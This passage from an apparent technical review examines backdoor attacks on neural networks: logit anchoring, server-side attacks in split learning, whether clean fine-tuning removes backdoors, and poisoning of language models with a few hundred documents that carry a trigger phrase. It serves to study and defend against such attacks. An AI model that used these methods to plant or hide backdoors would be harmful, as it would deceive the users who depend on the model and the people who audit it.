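Here $s_i(\theta,x)$ is the original network's score for class $i$, and $\delta$ is the change in the weights. Their formula for the extra clean loss of a linear classifier implies that, for small changes, this loss is at most about a quarter of the anchoring penalty. A small penalty therefore guarantees little extra loss on the inputs it covers. A large penalty does not necessarily mean a large extra loss, because raising every class's score by the same amount incurs a penalty but leaves the probabilities unchanged.

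Zhang and colleagues ran the same attack with and without anchoring. These are the results for attackers with 640 images or 64 sentences:

| Task | Clean accuracy drop without anchoring (points) | With anchoring | ASR without anchoring | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.14 | 0.31 | 97.6% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.89 | 0.49 | 96.3% | 94.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 12.88 | 10.85 | 90.1% | 88.4% |
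| SST-2 | 4.71 | 3.79 | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| IMDB | 14.68 | 8.74 | 99.96% | 99.88% |

Anchoring recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 and more than four fifths on CIFAR-100, but only a sixth on Tiny-ImageNet. The attacker had 640 images for Tiny-ImageNet's 200 classes, or about three per class, which is too few to represent the rest of the data well. The small sample can't be the whole explanation, since CIFAR-100 had only about six images per class. Zhang and colleagues also used a much weaker anchor on Tiny-ImageNet. They recommend choosing the strength that gives the highest sum of accuracy and ASR, because too strong an anchor weakens the backdoor.

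On CIFAR-100, anchoring raised accuracy by 2.4 points but lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 2.2 points. Some of the accuracy gain might therefore have come from trading away ASR, which the attacker could also have done by putting less weight on the trigger. On CIFAR-10 and IMDB, the ASR hardly changed, so anchoring must have improved the trade-off itself.

Both versions of the attack trained on labelled clean data, so the comparison measures how much accuracy the original network's outputs add beyond the labels, but not how much the labels alone preserved. With the full CIFAR-10 training set, the plain attack lost no accuracy, and anchoring added only 0.14 points, or 14 test images.

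The anchored network also matches the original's predictions more often. By the same calculation as before, anchoring with 640 images reduces the number of newly wrong test images from about 225 to about 90, and the number of newly right ones from 110 to just under 60.

Penalizing the distance the weights moved worked less well than anchoring, which holds the outputs in place. On CIFAR-10, the penalty cut the distance from 1.51 to 0.88, but accuracy rose by only 0.1 points and the ASR fell to 93.5%. The weights moved farther with anchoring (1.33), but the average squared change in an image's scores was smaller, at 0.36 compared with 1.16 for the penalty. This supports the view that the direction of the weight change matters more than its size.

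The attacker can recover accuracy without the original network's outputs. Zhang and colleagues also tried knowledge distillation, in which a network is trained to copy another network's scores, using three other clean networks. Copying one with the same architecture as the original gave 94.52% accuracy, slightly more than anchoring's 94.41%. Copying a smaller one, whose own accuracy was only 93.87%, still gave 94.32%. But the correlation with the original's right and wrong answers was at most 0.742, against 0.859 with anchoring, a difference that comparing accuracies alone would miss.

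### Split learning

The attacker in these experiments has clean images. But in split learning, an attacker may have neither the victim's images nor their labels, and must then get the benign signal from another source.

Split learning divides a neural network between a client, which owns the data, and a server, which does most of the computing. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak et al., 2025) describes it as suited to clients with sensitive data and weak hardware. For example, a hospital could use it to train a large network on its scans without sending them to anyone.

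In the basic version, the client runs each image through the first few layers and sends the resulting activations to the server. These activations are the intermediate data, or "smashed data". The server runs them through the remaining layers, compares the result with the label, and sends back a gradient, which tells the client how to adjust its own layers. The server needs the labels for this. In the U-shaped version, the client keeps the last layers as well as the first, so the labels stay with the client:

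$$\hat y=f_l\big(f_s(f_c(x))\big)$$

The client runs $f_c$ and $f_l$, and the server runs $f_s$. The server receives activations, returns activations, and later receives gradients, which it uses to train its layers.

### Dullahan

Pu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Dullahan*, describe an attack by the server in the U-shaped version. The server behaves honestly throughout training and changes nothing that it sends to the client. It does record the activations $e_i$ that arrive during the last epoch, which is the last pass through the client's training data. When training is over, it runs these activations through its honest layers $f_s^0$ and stores the outputs:

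$$o_i=f_s^0(e_i)$$

It then changes the weights of its own layers. One loss moves the output for triggered activations towards an output typical of the target class. The other is the repair term:

$$\big\|f_s(e_i)-o_i\big\|_2$$

This trains the altered layers to give the same outputs as the honest ones did. It requires no labels or outside data, and the server doesn't need to know what the client's images show. Other parts of the attack do require outside data.

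The repair term is close to logit anchoring. In these experiments the client's last part is a single linear layer, so if the server's output for an image changes by $\Delta$, the score for class $k$ changes by $w_k\cdot\Delta$, where $w_k$ holds that class's weights. The size of this change is at most $\|w_k\|\,\|\Delta\|$. The server does not have $w_k$, so it cannot identify which changes to its output would leave the class scores unchanged. It has to hold all of its outputs steady, which is stricter than holding ten class scores steady.

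Images that the honest network misclassified will tend to stay misclassified. The term controls behaviour on new images only as far as the server's layers generalise, because the recorded activations come from the client's training images. Some of these activations will also differ slightly from those the finished client network would produce, because the client's layers were still changing slightly during the last epoch.

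Pu and colleagues call this fine-tuning, but they optimise both losses at the same time. The repair loss starts at zero because the server's layers are still those of the honest model, and it takes effect only once the other loss has changed the weights. It therefore prevents damage while the backdoor is being implanted, rather than restoring a damaged model's accuracy in a separate stage.

They tested three networks on three datasets:

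| Network | Dataset | Clean accuracy before | After | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | MNIST | 99.20% | 99.26% | 94.2% |
| ResNet50 | Fashion-MNIST | 91.60% | 91.62% | 90.4% |
| ResNet50 | CIFAR-10 | 81.30% | 80.18% | 75.4% |
| ResNeXt50 | MNIST | 99.20% | 99.20% | 76.0% |
| ResNeXt50 | Fashion-MNIST | 90.50% | 90.48% | 81.3% |
| ResNeXt50 | CIFAR-10 | 83.00% | 81.95% | 79.4% |
| VGG16 | MNIST | 99.10% | 99.02% | 100% |
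| VGG16 | Fashion-MNIST | 92.40% | 91.97% | 98.3% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 83.80% | 82.62% | 81.4% |

Clean accuracy fell by 1.05 to 1.18 percentage points for the three CIFAR-10 networks, with the largest drop for VGG16. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST it fell by at most 0.43 points, and several of the differences are small enough to be chance. The CIFAR-10 networks probably lost more because their predictions were less certain to begin with, so the same disturbance to the server's outputs would change more of them. Their baseline accuracies of 81% to 84% are low for CIFAR-10, and a better-trained network might lose less.

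The limit of 1.18 points applies only to these nine results. When Pu and colleagues varied how much of the activation the trigger occupied, ResNet50 lost up to 2.2 points on CIFAR-10. When the attacker did not know the architecture of the client's layers, the three networks lost up to 3.0, 2.6 and 3.3 points. The repair term uses genuine activations either way, so the attacker's ignorance should not weaken it directly. But implantation training also ran longer in those tests, and a poor estimate of the client's layers may have made triggered activations harder to tell from clean ones. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

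Pu and colleagues also tested a defence in which the client adds random noise to the training images. The noise lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.6 to 7.0 points, and the backdoor lowered it by a further 0.5 to 1.7. The attack success rate stayed between 68.5% and 86.5%. A client who compared the result with a model trained without noise could easily blame the noise for the whole loss.

### How much the repair term recovers

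Pu and colleagues report no run without the repair term, so their table does not show how much accuracy it saves. Without the term, the server's layers could in principle learn to give the target output for every input, but training starts from a clean network and may stop long before that. If the trigger loss alone would have lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 40 points, the repair term prevented nearly all of that drop, but if it would have lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points, the term saved very little. Running the attack with and without the term and comparing accuracy at equal ASR would measure its effect.

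The nearest thing to such a test in split learning comes from an attack that mostly failed. Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek (2023), in *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning*, studied a server in the basic version, where it has the labels. The server trains on the honest client's activations and on triggered ones from a client of its own, and combines the two losses:

$$\alpha L_{\text{honest}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{trigger}}$$

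Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.04 removed most of the benign signal, but not all of it. The effect on clean accuracy depended on the network and where it was split. A small ResNet on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST lost noticeable accuracy at two of the three split points and almost none at the other. LeNet, an older and simpler network, stayed near its baseline on Fashion-MNIST in almost every setting, and its ASR at an $\alpha$ of 0.04 reached 73.5% in the best case. A weak benign signal can therefore be enough to preserve clean accuracy, at least on an easy task. But lowering $\alpha$ also strengthens the trigger loss, so either change may explain the ResNet's lower accuracy.

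In most of these experiments, clean accuracy stayed high but the backdoor failed, except on MNIST. Tajalli and colleagues attribute the failure to the server's lack of access to the client's layers. The server can influence those layers only through gradients, and the update to each client weight is the product of the gradient and the client's activations, which come from clean images. The client's layers are never trained on the trigger, so they may not learn to pass it on. MNIST images are so simple that the trigger probably survives a few layers that were not trained on it.

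Their other attack put a small network between client and server to make clean activations look like triggered ones. Accuracy was almost identical to the baseline, and the ASR was close to zero for most settings. If a backdoor has failed, preserved accuracy can't show how good the repair was, because there may have been no damage to repair. Dullahan avoids the difficulty by changing only the server's layers. The attack still depends on the trigger leaving a recognisable mark in the activations, which may be why its ASRs on CIFAR-10 are below 82%.

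### Attacks that also change the client's layers

Later attacks train the client's layers through the gradients. *Chronic Poisoning* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes one called SFI. The server has 500 to 2,500 labelled images resembling the client's, some with a trigger. It uses them to build a backdoored stand-in for the client's layers, then steers the real layers towards it.

Yu and colleagues note that an earlier method of steering would make the client's layers abandon what they had learned, and accuracy would drop sharply at the start. They therefore keep the ordinary classification loss active during the implantation, which is joint training with labelled data. The results on ResNet-18, with two ways of dividing the network, were:

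| Dataset | Clean accuracy drop, fewer client layers (points) | ASR | Clean accuracy drop, more client layers (points) | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.5 | 88.5% | 4.8 | 92.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.3 | 95.5% | 5.1 | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.1 | 86.8% | 5.7 | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.6 | 89.5% | 4.7 | 91.2% |

On MNIST, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 95.8% in the milder case, so the network made six times as many mistakes, though Yu and colleagues describe the impact on the main task as limited. Even the smallest loss in the table, 3.3 points, would lower the running example's accuracy from 95% to 91.7%, and the model would fail the user's test.

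*IBAS* (Xi, Peng and Tang, 2025) takes a simpler approach, in which the server replaces some of the activations it receives from the client, by default one in 32, with triggered ones labelled as the target class. The rest keep their correct labels and supply the benign signal. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 87.20% without an attack and between 84.24% and 86.32% with one, depending on the trigger. The ASRs ranged from 77.9% to 98.6%. Poisoning the training images directly also gave accuracies between 84.50% and 86.23%, so attacking through the activations seems to reduce accuracy no more than poisoning the images does. Some figures are uncertain because the paper prints two different results for what appears to be the same setting.

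The source of the benign signal may explain part of the difference between these attacks. In SFI, the server's layers train on the attacker's small dataset and then stay fixed during the implantation. Yu and colleagues found that more of this data reduced the damage to accuracy. Xi and colleagues found that shrinking the attacker's dataset lowered the ASR but not the accuracy, as expected if accuracy depends on the client's genuine activations. Dullahan also uses a whole epoch of genuine activations, and it loses the least accuracy. This explanation is plausible, but the effect has not been measured, since the three experiments used different networks and baselines and Dullahan never disturbs the client's layers.

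Xi and colleagues also reran the older attacks and got results that contradict the original papers. SFI on CIFAR-10 reached an accuracy of only 10% to 57%, where Yu and colleagues had reported 88.2% and 91.6%. The inserted network of Tajalli and colleagues had originally kept accuracy high with almost no attack success, but in the rerun its accuracy was 10% to 13% and its ASR 45% to 92%. One rerun of SFI had an accuracy of exactly 10% and an ASR of 100%, as a model would if it gave every image the target label. The reruns used a different network and different triggers, which the original attack settings may not have suited. Until someone independently repeats the comparison, neither set of figures reliably shows how well SFI preserves accuracy.

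### What a client can check after training

Some defences for split learning monitor the training. In SplitGuard, as Xi and colleagues describe it, the client deliberately sends some wrong labels and checks whether the server's gradients react as they should. This can't detect an attack like Dullahan, in which the server behaves honestly until training ends. Other defences protect the server. Security Boulevard's *SafeSplit* (2025) describes a way for the server to filter out malicious clients, but this doesn't help a client whose server is malicious. Shabbir and colleagues list the lack of robust ways to verify training integrity among split learning's weaknesses.

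A client can still measure accuracy on its own held-out images, but the result means little without a baseline model. A client who turned to split learning for lack of computing power probably can't train one alone, though it could train a second copy with an unrelated provider. Comparing the two should reveal a drop of three to six points, as in SFI, but would not reveal most of the drops in Dullahan's table.

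A more sensitive test is available if the attack comes after training. At the end of training, the client sends activations for a fixed set of images and stores what the server returns. Later it sends the same activations again. An honest server with finished weights should return the same numbers, apart from tiny rounding differences, provided it runs the network in the same mode both times. The repair term keeps an altered server's outputs close to the old ones, but not identical. In the anchored network of Zhang and colleagues, accuracy fell by the equivalent of 31 images in 10,000, while around 145 images switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The underlying scores would change on many more.

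This comparison shows only that the weights have changed, which would also happen in a legitimate update. It also fails if the server altered the network before the client stored its reference outputs, as in SFI and IBAS, or if the server uses a different copy of the network for the test than for normal work.

Pu and colleagues conclude that clients need to examine the server's network after training, but they do not test a method for doing so. The client would need the server's layers to do this. Tajalli and colleagues mention that a trusted third party usually stores both parts of the model, so in that arrangement the client could assemble the whole network and run a backdoor detector on it. The detector might still miss a backdoor. When Zhang and colleagues tried two detection methods on CIFAR-10, one easily found a backdoor trained from scratch but missed those added to a clean network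 that was already trained, and the other had the most difficulty with the anchored backdoor.

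## What benign fine-tuning does to the backdoor itself

An attacker and a defender may both train a backdoored model on similar data without the trigger, the attacker to recover clean accuracy while keeping the backdoor, and the defender in the hope of removing it. Schneider and colleagues describe the usual form of this defence, in which the defender fine-tunes the model on a small dataset from a trustworthy source, with weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Training on clean images should push useful weights back up, while weights that serve only the trigger should shrink.

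Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor. Researchers have measured attack success rates below 10% and close to 100% afterward, sometimes for the same type of attack.

### Why clean training can leave the backdoor alone

The clean loss is an average over clean images, so it doesn't depend directly on what the model does with triggered ones. Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, write down what a defender would ideally minimise:

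$$L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)-L_{\text{trig}}(\theta)$$

$L_{\text{trig}}$ is low when the trigger works, so the defender wants it to be high but can't compute it without knowing the trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises only $L_{\text{clean}}$, so the backdoor fades only if the updates happen to disturb the weights it uses.

How much they disturb those weights depends partly on the attacker's own training. Suppose the attacker has minimised $L_{\text{trig}}+\lambda L_{\text{clean}}$. At the minimum the two slopes cancel, so $\nabla L_{\text{trig}}=-\lambda\nabla L_{\text{clean}}$. If the defender now takes a small step of size $\eta$ down the slope of the clean loss, on the same data, the loss on triggered images changes by

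$$\Delta L_{\text{trig}}\approx \eta\,\lambda\,\|\nabla L_{\text{clean}}\|^2$$

This is never negative, so the step can only weaken the backdoor. However, if the network already meets both goals, $\nabla L_{\text{clean}}$ is zero and the step does nothing. An attacker who has repaired the clean accuracy has also removed most of the gradient that would have driven the defender's updates. Fine-tuning can therefore serve both attacker and defender, because it weakens a backdoor that still conflicts with the primary task but has little effect on one that doesn't.

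Real fine-tuning differs from this calculation in ways that help the defender. The defender's images usually differ from the attacker's, and training uses small batches, whose individual slopes can be nonzero even where the average slope is zero. Large steps can also move the weights far from the attacker's minimum.

A backdoor can lose much of its strength before the ASR falls at all, provided the trigger initially raises the target class's score by much more than it needs to. The lorry scores 12 for "lorry" and 5 for "frog", so the trigger has to add more than 7 to the "frog" score. If it adds 20 and fine-tuning halves that to 10, the model still classifies the lorry as a frog. If it adds only 10, halving it to 5 makes the attack fail.

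### Partial and full tuning

People who reuse a pretrained network often treat it as two parts. The feature extractor, which contains most of the layers, turns an image into a list of numbers, and a small classifier at the end turns those numbers into a class. The user trains only the classifier in partial tuning and both parts in full tuning.

Pang and colleagues compared the two in the 2022 version of *TrojanZoo*, with the same dataset for the attacker and the user. The ASRs on CIFAR-10 were:

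| Attack | No tuning | Partial tuning | Full tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.4% | 72.3% | 30.4% |
| TrojanNN | 91.5% | 89.6% | 27.1% |
| Reflection Backdoor | 79.2% | 77.0% | 12.4% |
| Latent Backdoor | 100% | 100% | 95.3% |
| IMC | 100% | 99.9% | 88.7% |

Partial tuning did almost nothing to the backdoor. Replacing the classifier with a different kind did not help much either, as BadNets still had an ASR of 66.0% with a random forest. The backdoor evidently sits in the feature extractor, which gives triggered images features like those of the target class. A new classifier that learns to recognise frogs from those features will therefore label the triggered images as frogs too.

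Full tuning greatly reduced the ASR of three attacks but not of Latent Backdoor or IMC. In Latent Backdoor, the attacker trains the feature extractor to give triggered images the average features of the target class, rather than training the network on its final answer. If that class is "frog", the user's clean training has to keep real frogs in it, which probably helps keep anything with the same features there too. IMC adjusts the trigger and network together, which may leave a wide margin that tuning would have to erode.

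Those two attacks lost their advantage when the user's data changed. Pang and colleagues also transferred backdoored networks from a ten-class version of ImageNet to CIFAR-10, this time with an opaque patch. BadNets kept an ASR of 77.0%, while IMC fell to 14.3% and Latent Backdoor to 10.0%, roughly the level of chance. They suggest that the stronger attacks fit the original training data too closely to survive the transfer. A claim that a backdoor survives fine-tuning is therefore incomplete without a description of the fine-tuning data.

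Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, found an even larger difference for BadEncoder, an attack on feature extractors that learn from unlabelled images. They took a backdoored extractor trained on CIFAR-10 and adapted it to another ten-class image dataset, STL-10. The ASR was 99.8% when they trained only the classifier, but fell to 12.7% within one epoch when they trained the whole network. Users who adapt such a model often train all of it anyway to get better accuracy, so for them the defence requires no extra work.

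### The backdoor region

Full tuning changes every weight, but perhaps not by enough. Wei and colleagues studied four attacks on a residual network. One was BadNets. WaNet warps the image slightly, and the other two, Input-aware and SSBA, give every image its own trigger. To make sure that a shortage of data couldn't explain a failure, they fine-tuned with all the clean images they had. They then drew a straight line through the weights before and after:

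$$\theta(t)=\theta_0+t\,(\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_0)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the backdoored network, at $t=0$, and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ is the fine-tuned one, at $t=1$. Values of $t$ between 1 and 2 continue in the same direction past $\theta_{\text{ft}}$.

Between $t=0$ and $t=1$, clean loss fell and clean accuracy improved for all four attacks. The loss on triggered images stayed low for every attack except BadNets, so the other three backdoors still worked. Wei and colleagues call this a "backdoor region" that ordinary fine-tuning has trouble leaving. Beyond $t=1$, the loss on triggered images rose substantially and the ASR dropped, but clean loss changed little, so a defender who monitors only clean loss has no reason to move to these better weights.

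Their explanation is the quadratic approximation that also describes how implanting a backdoor harms the primary task, with the roles reversed. If the attacker's weights sit at a minimum of the loss on triggered images, then

$$L_{\text{trig}}(\theta(t))-L_{\text{trig}}(\theta_0)\approx\frac{t^2}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H_{\text{trig}}\,\delta$$

where $\delta=\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_0$ and $H_{\text{trig}}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of that loss. Going twice as far does four times the damage to the backdoor. This holds only if the loss curves upwards in the direction of $\delta$. Where it is flat, the weights can move a long way and the trigger will still work.

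Wei and colleagues used this to build a defence that pushes the weights as far from their starting point as possible while keeping clean loss under a set limit. A network whose weights move far during training on a few clean images tends to overfit those images, so the method measures distance in only some of the layers. Doubling all the weights in the final layer would also add a lot of distance without changing any of the network's answers, so the method controls the size of the weights too. Wei and colleagues report that the defence matched and often outperformed eight others across seven attacks.

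### The learning rate

Large updates can also move the model out of the region. In 2022, Sha and colleagues claimed that fine-tuning was enough to remove backdoors if the defender chose a suitable learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

Sha and colleagues' hardest case was an already trained CIFAR-10 classifier, backdoored with a trigger blended faintly across the whole image. The attacker had altered 10% of the training images, and the defender had a clean copy of the full training set. After 100 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, the attack success rate was still 97.8%. It fell to 8.1% when they then used a schedule in which the learning rate repeatedly climbs to a high peak and drops back, with lower peaks later. The high rates make the network lose its response to the trigger, and the low rates let it recover its clean accuracy.

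Separate tests with constant learning rates support this account. At the lowest rate the ASR remained high after 100 epochs. At ten times that rate the network forgot the trigger gradually, and at a far higher one it forgot within a single epoch, but clean accuracy also fell. So the paper's title is too strong if it means fine-tuning as most people practise it. (It's hard to say whether an ASR of 8.1% means that the backdoor was gone. A clean classifier like the one in the running example would score about 0.6%, or roughly 10% if the count included genuine members of the target class.)

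Ordinary fine-tuning weakened the backdoor more when the user had a new task. Sha and colleagues adapted a network with a BadNets backdoor from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, and the ASR fell from 94.5% to 37.8% after one epoch and 22.1% after 100. The clean loss starts higher on a new task, so the updates are larger. Sha and colleagues' own schedule lowered the ASR to 9.6% within three epochs.

### Orthogonality

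Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, attribute the backdoor's persistence to the direction of the updates rather than their size. (This is not the Zhang group that proposed logit anchoring.) They noticed that a network trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 data learns the backdoor within about ten epochs and the primary task much more slowly. They therefore treat the two as successive tasks and ask whether learning the primary task makes the network forget the backdoor.

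Let $\theta_b$ be the weights once the network has learned the backdoor and $\theta_c$ the weights after it has also learned the clean task. For a triggered image $x_b$, a linear approximation of the network's output gives

$$f(x_b;\theta_c)\approx f(x_b;\theta_b)+\nabla f(x_b;\theta_b)^{\top}(\theta_c-\theta_b)$$

If clean training moves the weights at right angles to the gradient for $x_b$, the last term is zero and the response to the trigger stays the same. This is the paper's first theorem. It follows almost immediately from the assumption of a right angle, so its relevance to trained networks depends on whether their angles are close to 90 degrees.

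Their second theorem allows for imperfect angles. Write $c(x_b)$ for the change that clean training makes to the output on a triggered image. Then

$$\text{backdoor risk after}\;\le\;2\,(\text{backdoor risk before})+2\,\mathbb{E}\big[c(x_b)^2\big]$$

Risk here means squared error, and the factors of 2 come from the inequality $(p+q)^2 \le 2p^2+2q^2$. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues show that the last term is small when the gradients for clean and triggered images barely overlap, so the theorem can guarantee that a backdoor persists. They also take the theorem to mean that a large overlap makes the backdoor fade, but this doesn't follow, because the risk can be low even when its upper limit is high.

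In one experiment, a ResNet-18 trained for ten epochs on data with a BadNets trigger, then for another hundred on clean data alone. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 91%, and the attack success rate was 100% at both points. The network must have learned a lot about ordinary images in the second stage without losing the backdoor, which casts doubt on the idea that distance from the starting weights determines whether a backdoor survives.

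The angle between the two tasks was 72.55 degrees at the end. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues count anything around 70 degrees as orthogonal in a deep network. That is generous, because the cosine of 72.55 degrees is 0.30, and two random directions in a space of millions of weights would be very close to 90 degrees apart. The tasks overlapped somewhat, but the backdoor probably had enough margin to absorb the effect.

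BadNets, the attack that survived here, was the one exception Wei and colleagues found to the backdoor region, but it lost more than half its ASR under full tuning in tests by Pang and colleagues. Differences in set-up could explain the discrepancy. Pang's patch was 80% transparent and had an initial ASR of only 72.4%, so the backdoor was weaker from the start. Learning rates may differ too. The theory assumes a low learning rate and weights that stay close enough to their starting point for the linear approximation to hold, so it doesn't conflict with the success of high learning rates in 2022.

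Orthogonality can also help the defender. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues argue that pruning, which deletes suspicious units from the network, works best against highly orthogonal backdoors, as do methods that steer the network away from the backdoor's features. Clean training can easily miss a backdoor that occupies its own part of the network, but a defender who finds it can remove it easily. A backdoor triggered by a combination of ordinary objects shares weights with the primary task, so it is hard to remove without damaging the rest of the network. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tested twelve defences against fourteen attacks, and each defence failed against at least one attack.

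### Putting the backdoor back

A low ASR after treatment may mean that the backdoor is gone, or only that it has become too weak to change an answer. To find out which, Sha and colleagues gave treated networks to an attacker who knew the original trigger and could retrain the weights.

Fine-tuning cut the ASR of a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10 from 95.4% to 7.3%, but an attacker who then retrained the network with 10% of the training data poisoned raised it back to 93.5% within two epochs. A clean network needed seven epochs to reach a similar level. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the clean network took 15 epochs to reach 81.9%, while networks treated with the various defences exceeded that in three to six. At 0.1%, the fine-tuned network resisted the attack better. Its ASR was 2.3% after three epochs, compared with 76.3% for a network treated with a rival method, Anti-Backdoor Learning.

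Sha and colleagues write that existing defences generally make a model easier to backdoor again, but conclude elsewhere that their own method has no strong effect on re-injection. These statements don't fit together, and the paper's figures at the two higher poisoning rates support the first. Part of the speed-up may not come from a leftover backdoor, since a network that has just trained at a high learning rate might learn any new pattern faster. Comparing the previously backdoored network with a clean one given the same fine-tuning would settle this.

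More recent evidence does suggest that traces of the backdoor remain after a defence. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a test devised by Min and colleagues. They took networks treated with three leading defences and retrained them for a few epochs on data with a small number of poisoned examples. In most cases the ASR rose above 80%. Clean networks resisted the same retraining, so the defended ones must have retained something of the backdoor. This matters most to a user if someone else will later retrain the model on data the user hasn't checked.

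Zhu and colleagues treat the removal of a backdoor as deliberate forgetting. A network first learns the clean task, then the backdoor, then an unlearning task that the defender designs. Research on continual learning has found that a new task erases an old one most thoroughly when the two are similar. Zhu and colleagues therefore require the unlearning task to be aligned with the backdoor task and orthogonal to the clean task. Clean fine-tuning does not meet this condition, because it closely resembles the clean task, which the defender wants to keep.

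In the earlier example with two weights, $a$ raised the "frog" score of every image, and $b$ raised it only for images with the patch. Clean images never involve $b$, however many the defender uses, but a patched lorry labelled "lorry" would. Since the defender doesn't have the patch, Zhu and colleagues search for small alterations that affect the network as the trigger would but leave the image's content recognisable. They then train the network to label the altered images correctly. They report that this removes backdoors almost completely, including those with low orthogonality, and that the ASR is low after attempts at reactivation. The method depends on how well the search approximates the real trigger. Training on altered images also often lowers clean accuracy, a problem they acknowledge in earlier versions of the idea.

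### How much clean data the defender has

In most of these experiments, the defender had a full training set. Sha and colleagues' schedule still lowered the blended trigger's ASR to 4.4% with a fifth of the clean CIFAR-10 training images, but the ASR stayed at 95.4% with a tenth. They could compensate for the missing data by tripling the peak learning rate, which lowered the ASR on CIFAR-100 from 98.8% to 0.4%.

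Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning is Not Fine*, measured how the amount of clean fine-tuning data affects backdoors in graph neural networks. These models classify structures made of linked parts, such as molecules, and the trigger is a small change to the links or parts. The researchers attacked three types of network on PROTEINS, a dataset of protein structures, then fine-tuned them on different shares of clean data. Before fine-tuning, the average ASR was 93.9% and the average clean accuracy was 74.4%.

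| Network | ASR with 5% of clean data | Clean accuracy | ASR with 20% of clean data | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 84.4% | 71.8% | 63.4% | 74.5% |
| GAT | 86.0% | 69.2% | 38.9% | 72.5% |
| GIN | 42.5% | 59.7% | 22.9% | 69.9% |

More data improved both measures for every network. The paper's abstract states that fine-tuning needs 20% of the clean data to bring the ASR below 25%, but only GIN's ASR fell that far. Even GIN's result is hard to interpret because PROTEINS has two classes, so every misclassified protein from the non-target class counts as a successful attack. A clean network that is wrong about a quarter of the time could therefore have an ASR of around 25%. GIN may have lost its backdoor completely, but GCN, with an ASR of 63.4%, clearly kept at least part of its backdoor.

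Zhang, Sun and colleagues also propose a defense for use with little data. They fine-tune one copy of the network, then train the backdoored one to match that copy's internal responses and outputs. With 3% of the clean data, they report ASRs below 5% and an accuracy loss of at most five percentage points.

### Language models

Language models go through far more clean training than any image classifier, but Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that this doesn't easily remove a backdoor. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and scattered poisoned documents at random through the training text. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100.

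The largest model was trained on about 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with an average of roughly a billion tokens of other text between one poisoned document and the next. The effect of each document evidently lasted long enough for the next one to add to it. Souly and colleagues also halved and doubled the amount of text for the two smaller models, and attack success stayed similar. Larger models might learn more from each example, which would offset the extra clean text, but that would not explain the similar results when model size stayed the same.

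That experiment mixed clean and poisoned text until the end. To see what happens when the poisoning stops, they resumed training Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point of its training. This time the backdoor made the model switch from English to German. Once the ASR reached about 100%, they continued training on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps.

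During benign fine-tuning, the ASR declined slowly, at a rate that depended on how Souly and colleagues had mixed in the poisoned examples, although every mixture had started from a nearly perfect ASR. In one case the ASR fell faster than in another at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. They had only three such cases and draw no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last. Two models with the same ASR when the poisoning ends can thus differ a good deal later, and a single measurement of ASR won't predict which will recover.

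The clean phase was also short. It lasted 3,000 steps, only about 4% of the roughly 71,000 that Pythia had left at the halfway point of training. A backdoor planted midway through a real training run would be followed by much more clean text, and the curves can't be extended that far with any confidence. The results also don't show how clean training affected the model's general ability, because "clean accuracy" in this experiment is the share of texts without the trigger in which the model doesn't switch language.

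### What decides the outcome, and what it costs

The length of fine-tuning doesn't reliably predict whether a backdoor will survive. Some backdoors were untouched after a hundred epochs, while others were nearly eliminated after one. The best evidence is about which layers the defender trains and how large the updates are, because researchers varied each of these while keeping the attack the same. Training only the final classifier does little against a backdoor in the feature extractor. Training all the layers at a low learning rate works against some attacks, and a higher rate works against more of them. The amount of clean data limits how high the defender can set the rate before the network gets worse at its primary task.

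The attacker's choices account for much of the remaining variation. A backdoor with a wide margin, or one that uses weights that clean images hardly affect, can survive fine-tuning even when the defender does everything else right. Orthogonality is a plausible reason for this, but the evidence for it is weaker because attacks with different angles also differ in their triggers and strength.

With plenty of clean data, fine-tuning can lower accuracy only slightly or not at all. The schedule in the 2022 study left the CIFAR-10 classifier with the blended trigger at 93.7% accuracy. With a tenth of the data, raising the peak learning rate enough to remove backdoors lowered that classifier's accuracy from 91.9% to 88.1%. A loss that large would make the classifier in the running example fail its user's accuracy test. Pang and colleagues found that pruning before fine-tuning cut the ASR of BadNets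 by 82.9 points but that of Latent Backdoor by only 27.6, and they describe the drop in accuracy from such methods as significant.

Clean accuracy can recover fully whether or not the backdoor is gone, so the defender can't use it to decide when to stop fine-tuning. As a partial check, the defender can plant a backdoor with a known trigger in a copy of the model, apply the planned fine-tuning, and test whether the backdoor still works. If the known backdoor survives, the fine-tuning is too weak, but a better-made backdoor might remain even if the known one disappears.

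## How results are reported and compared

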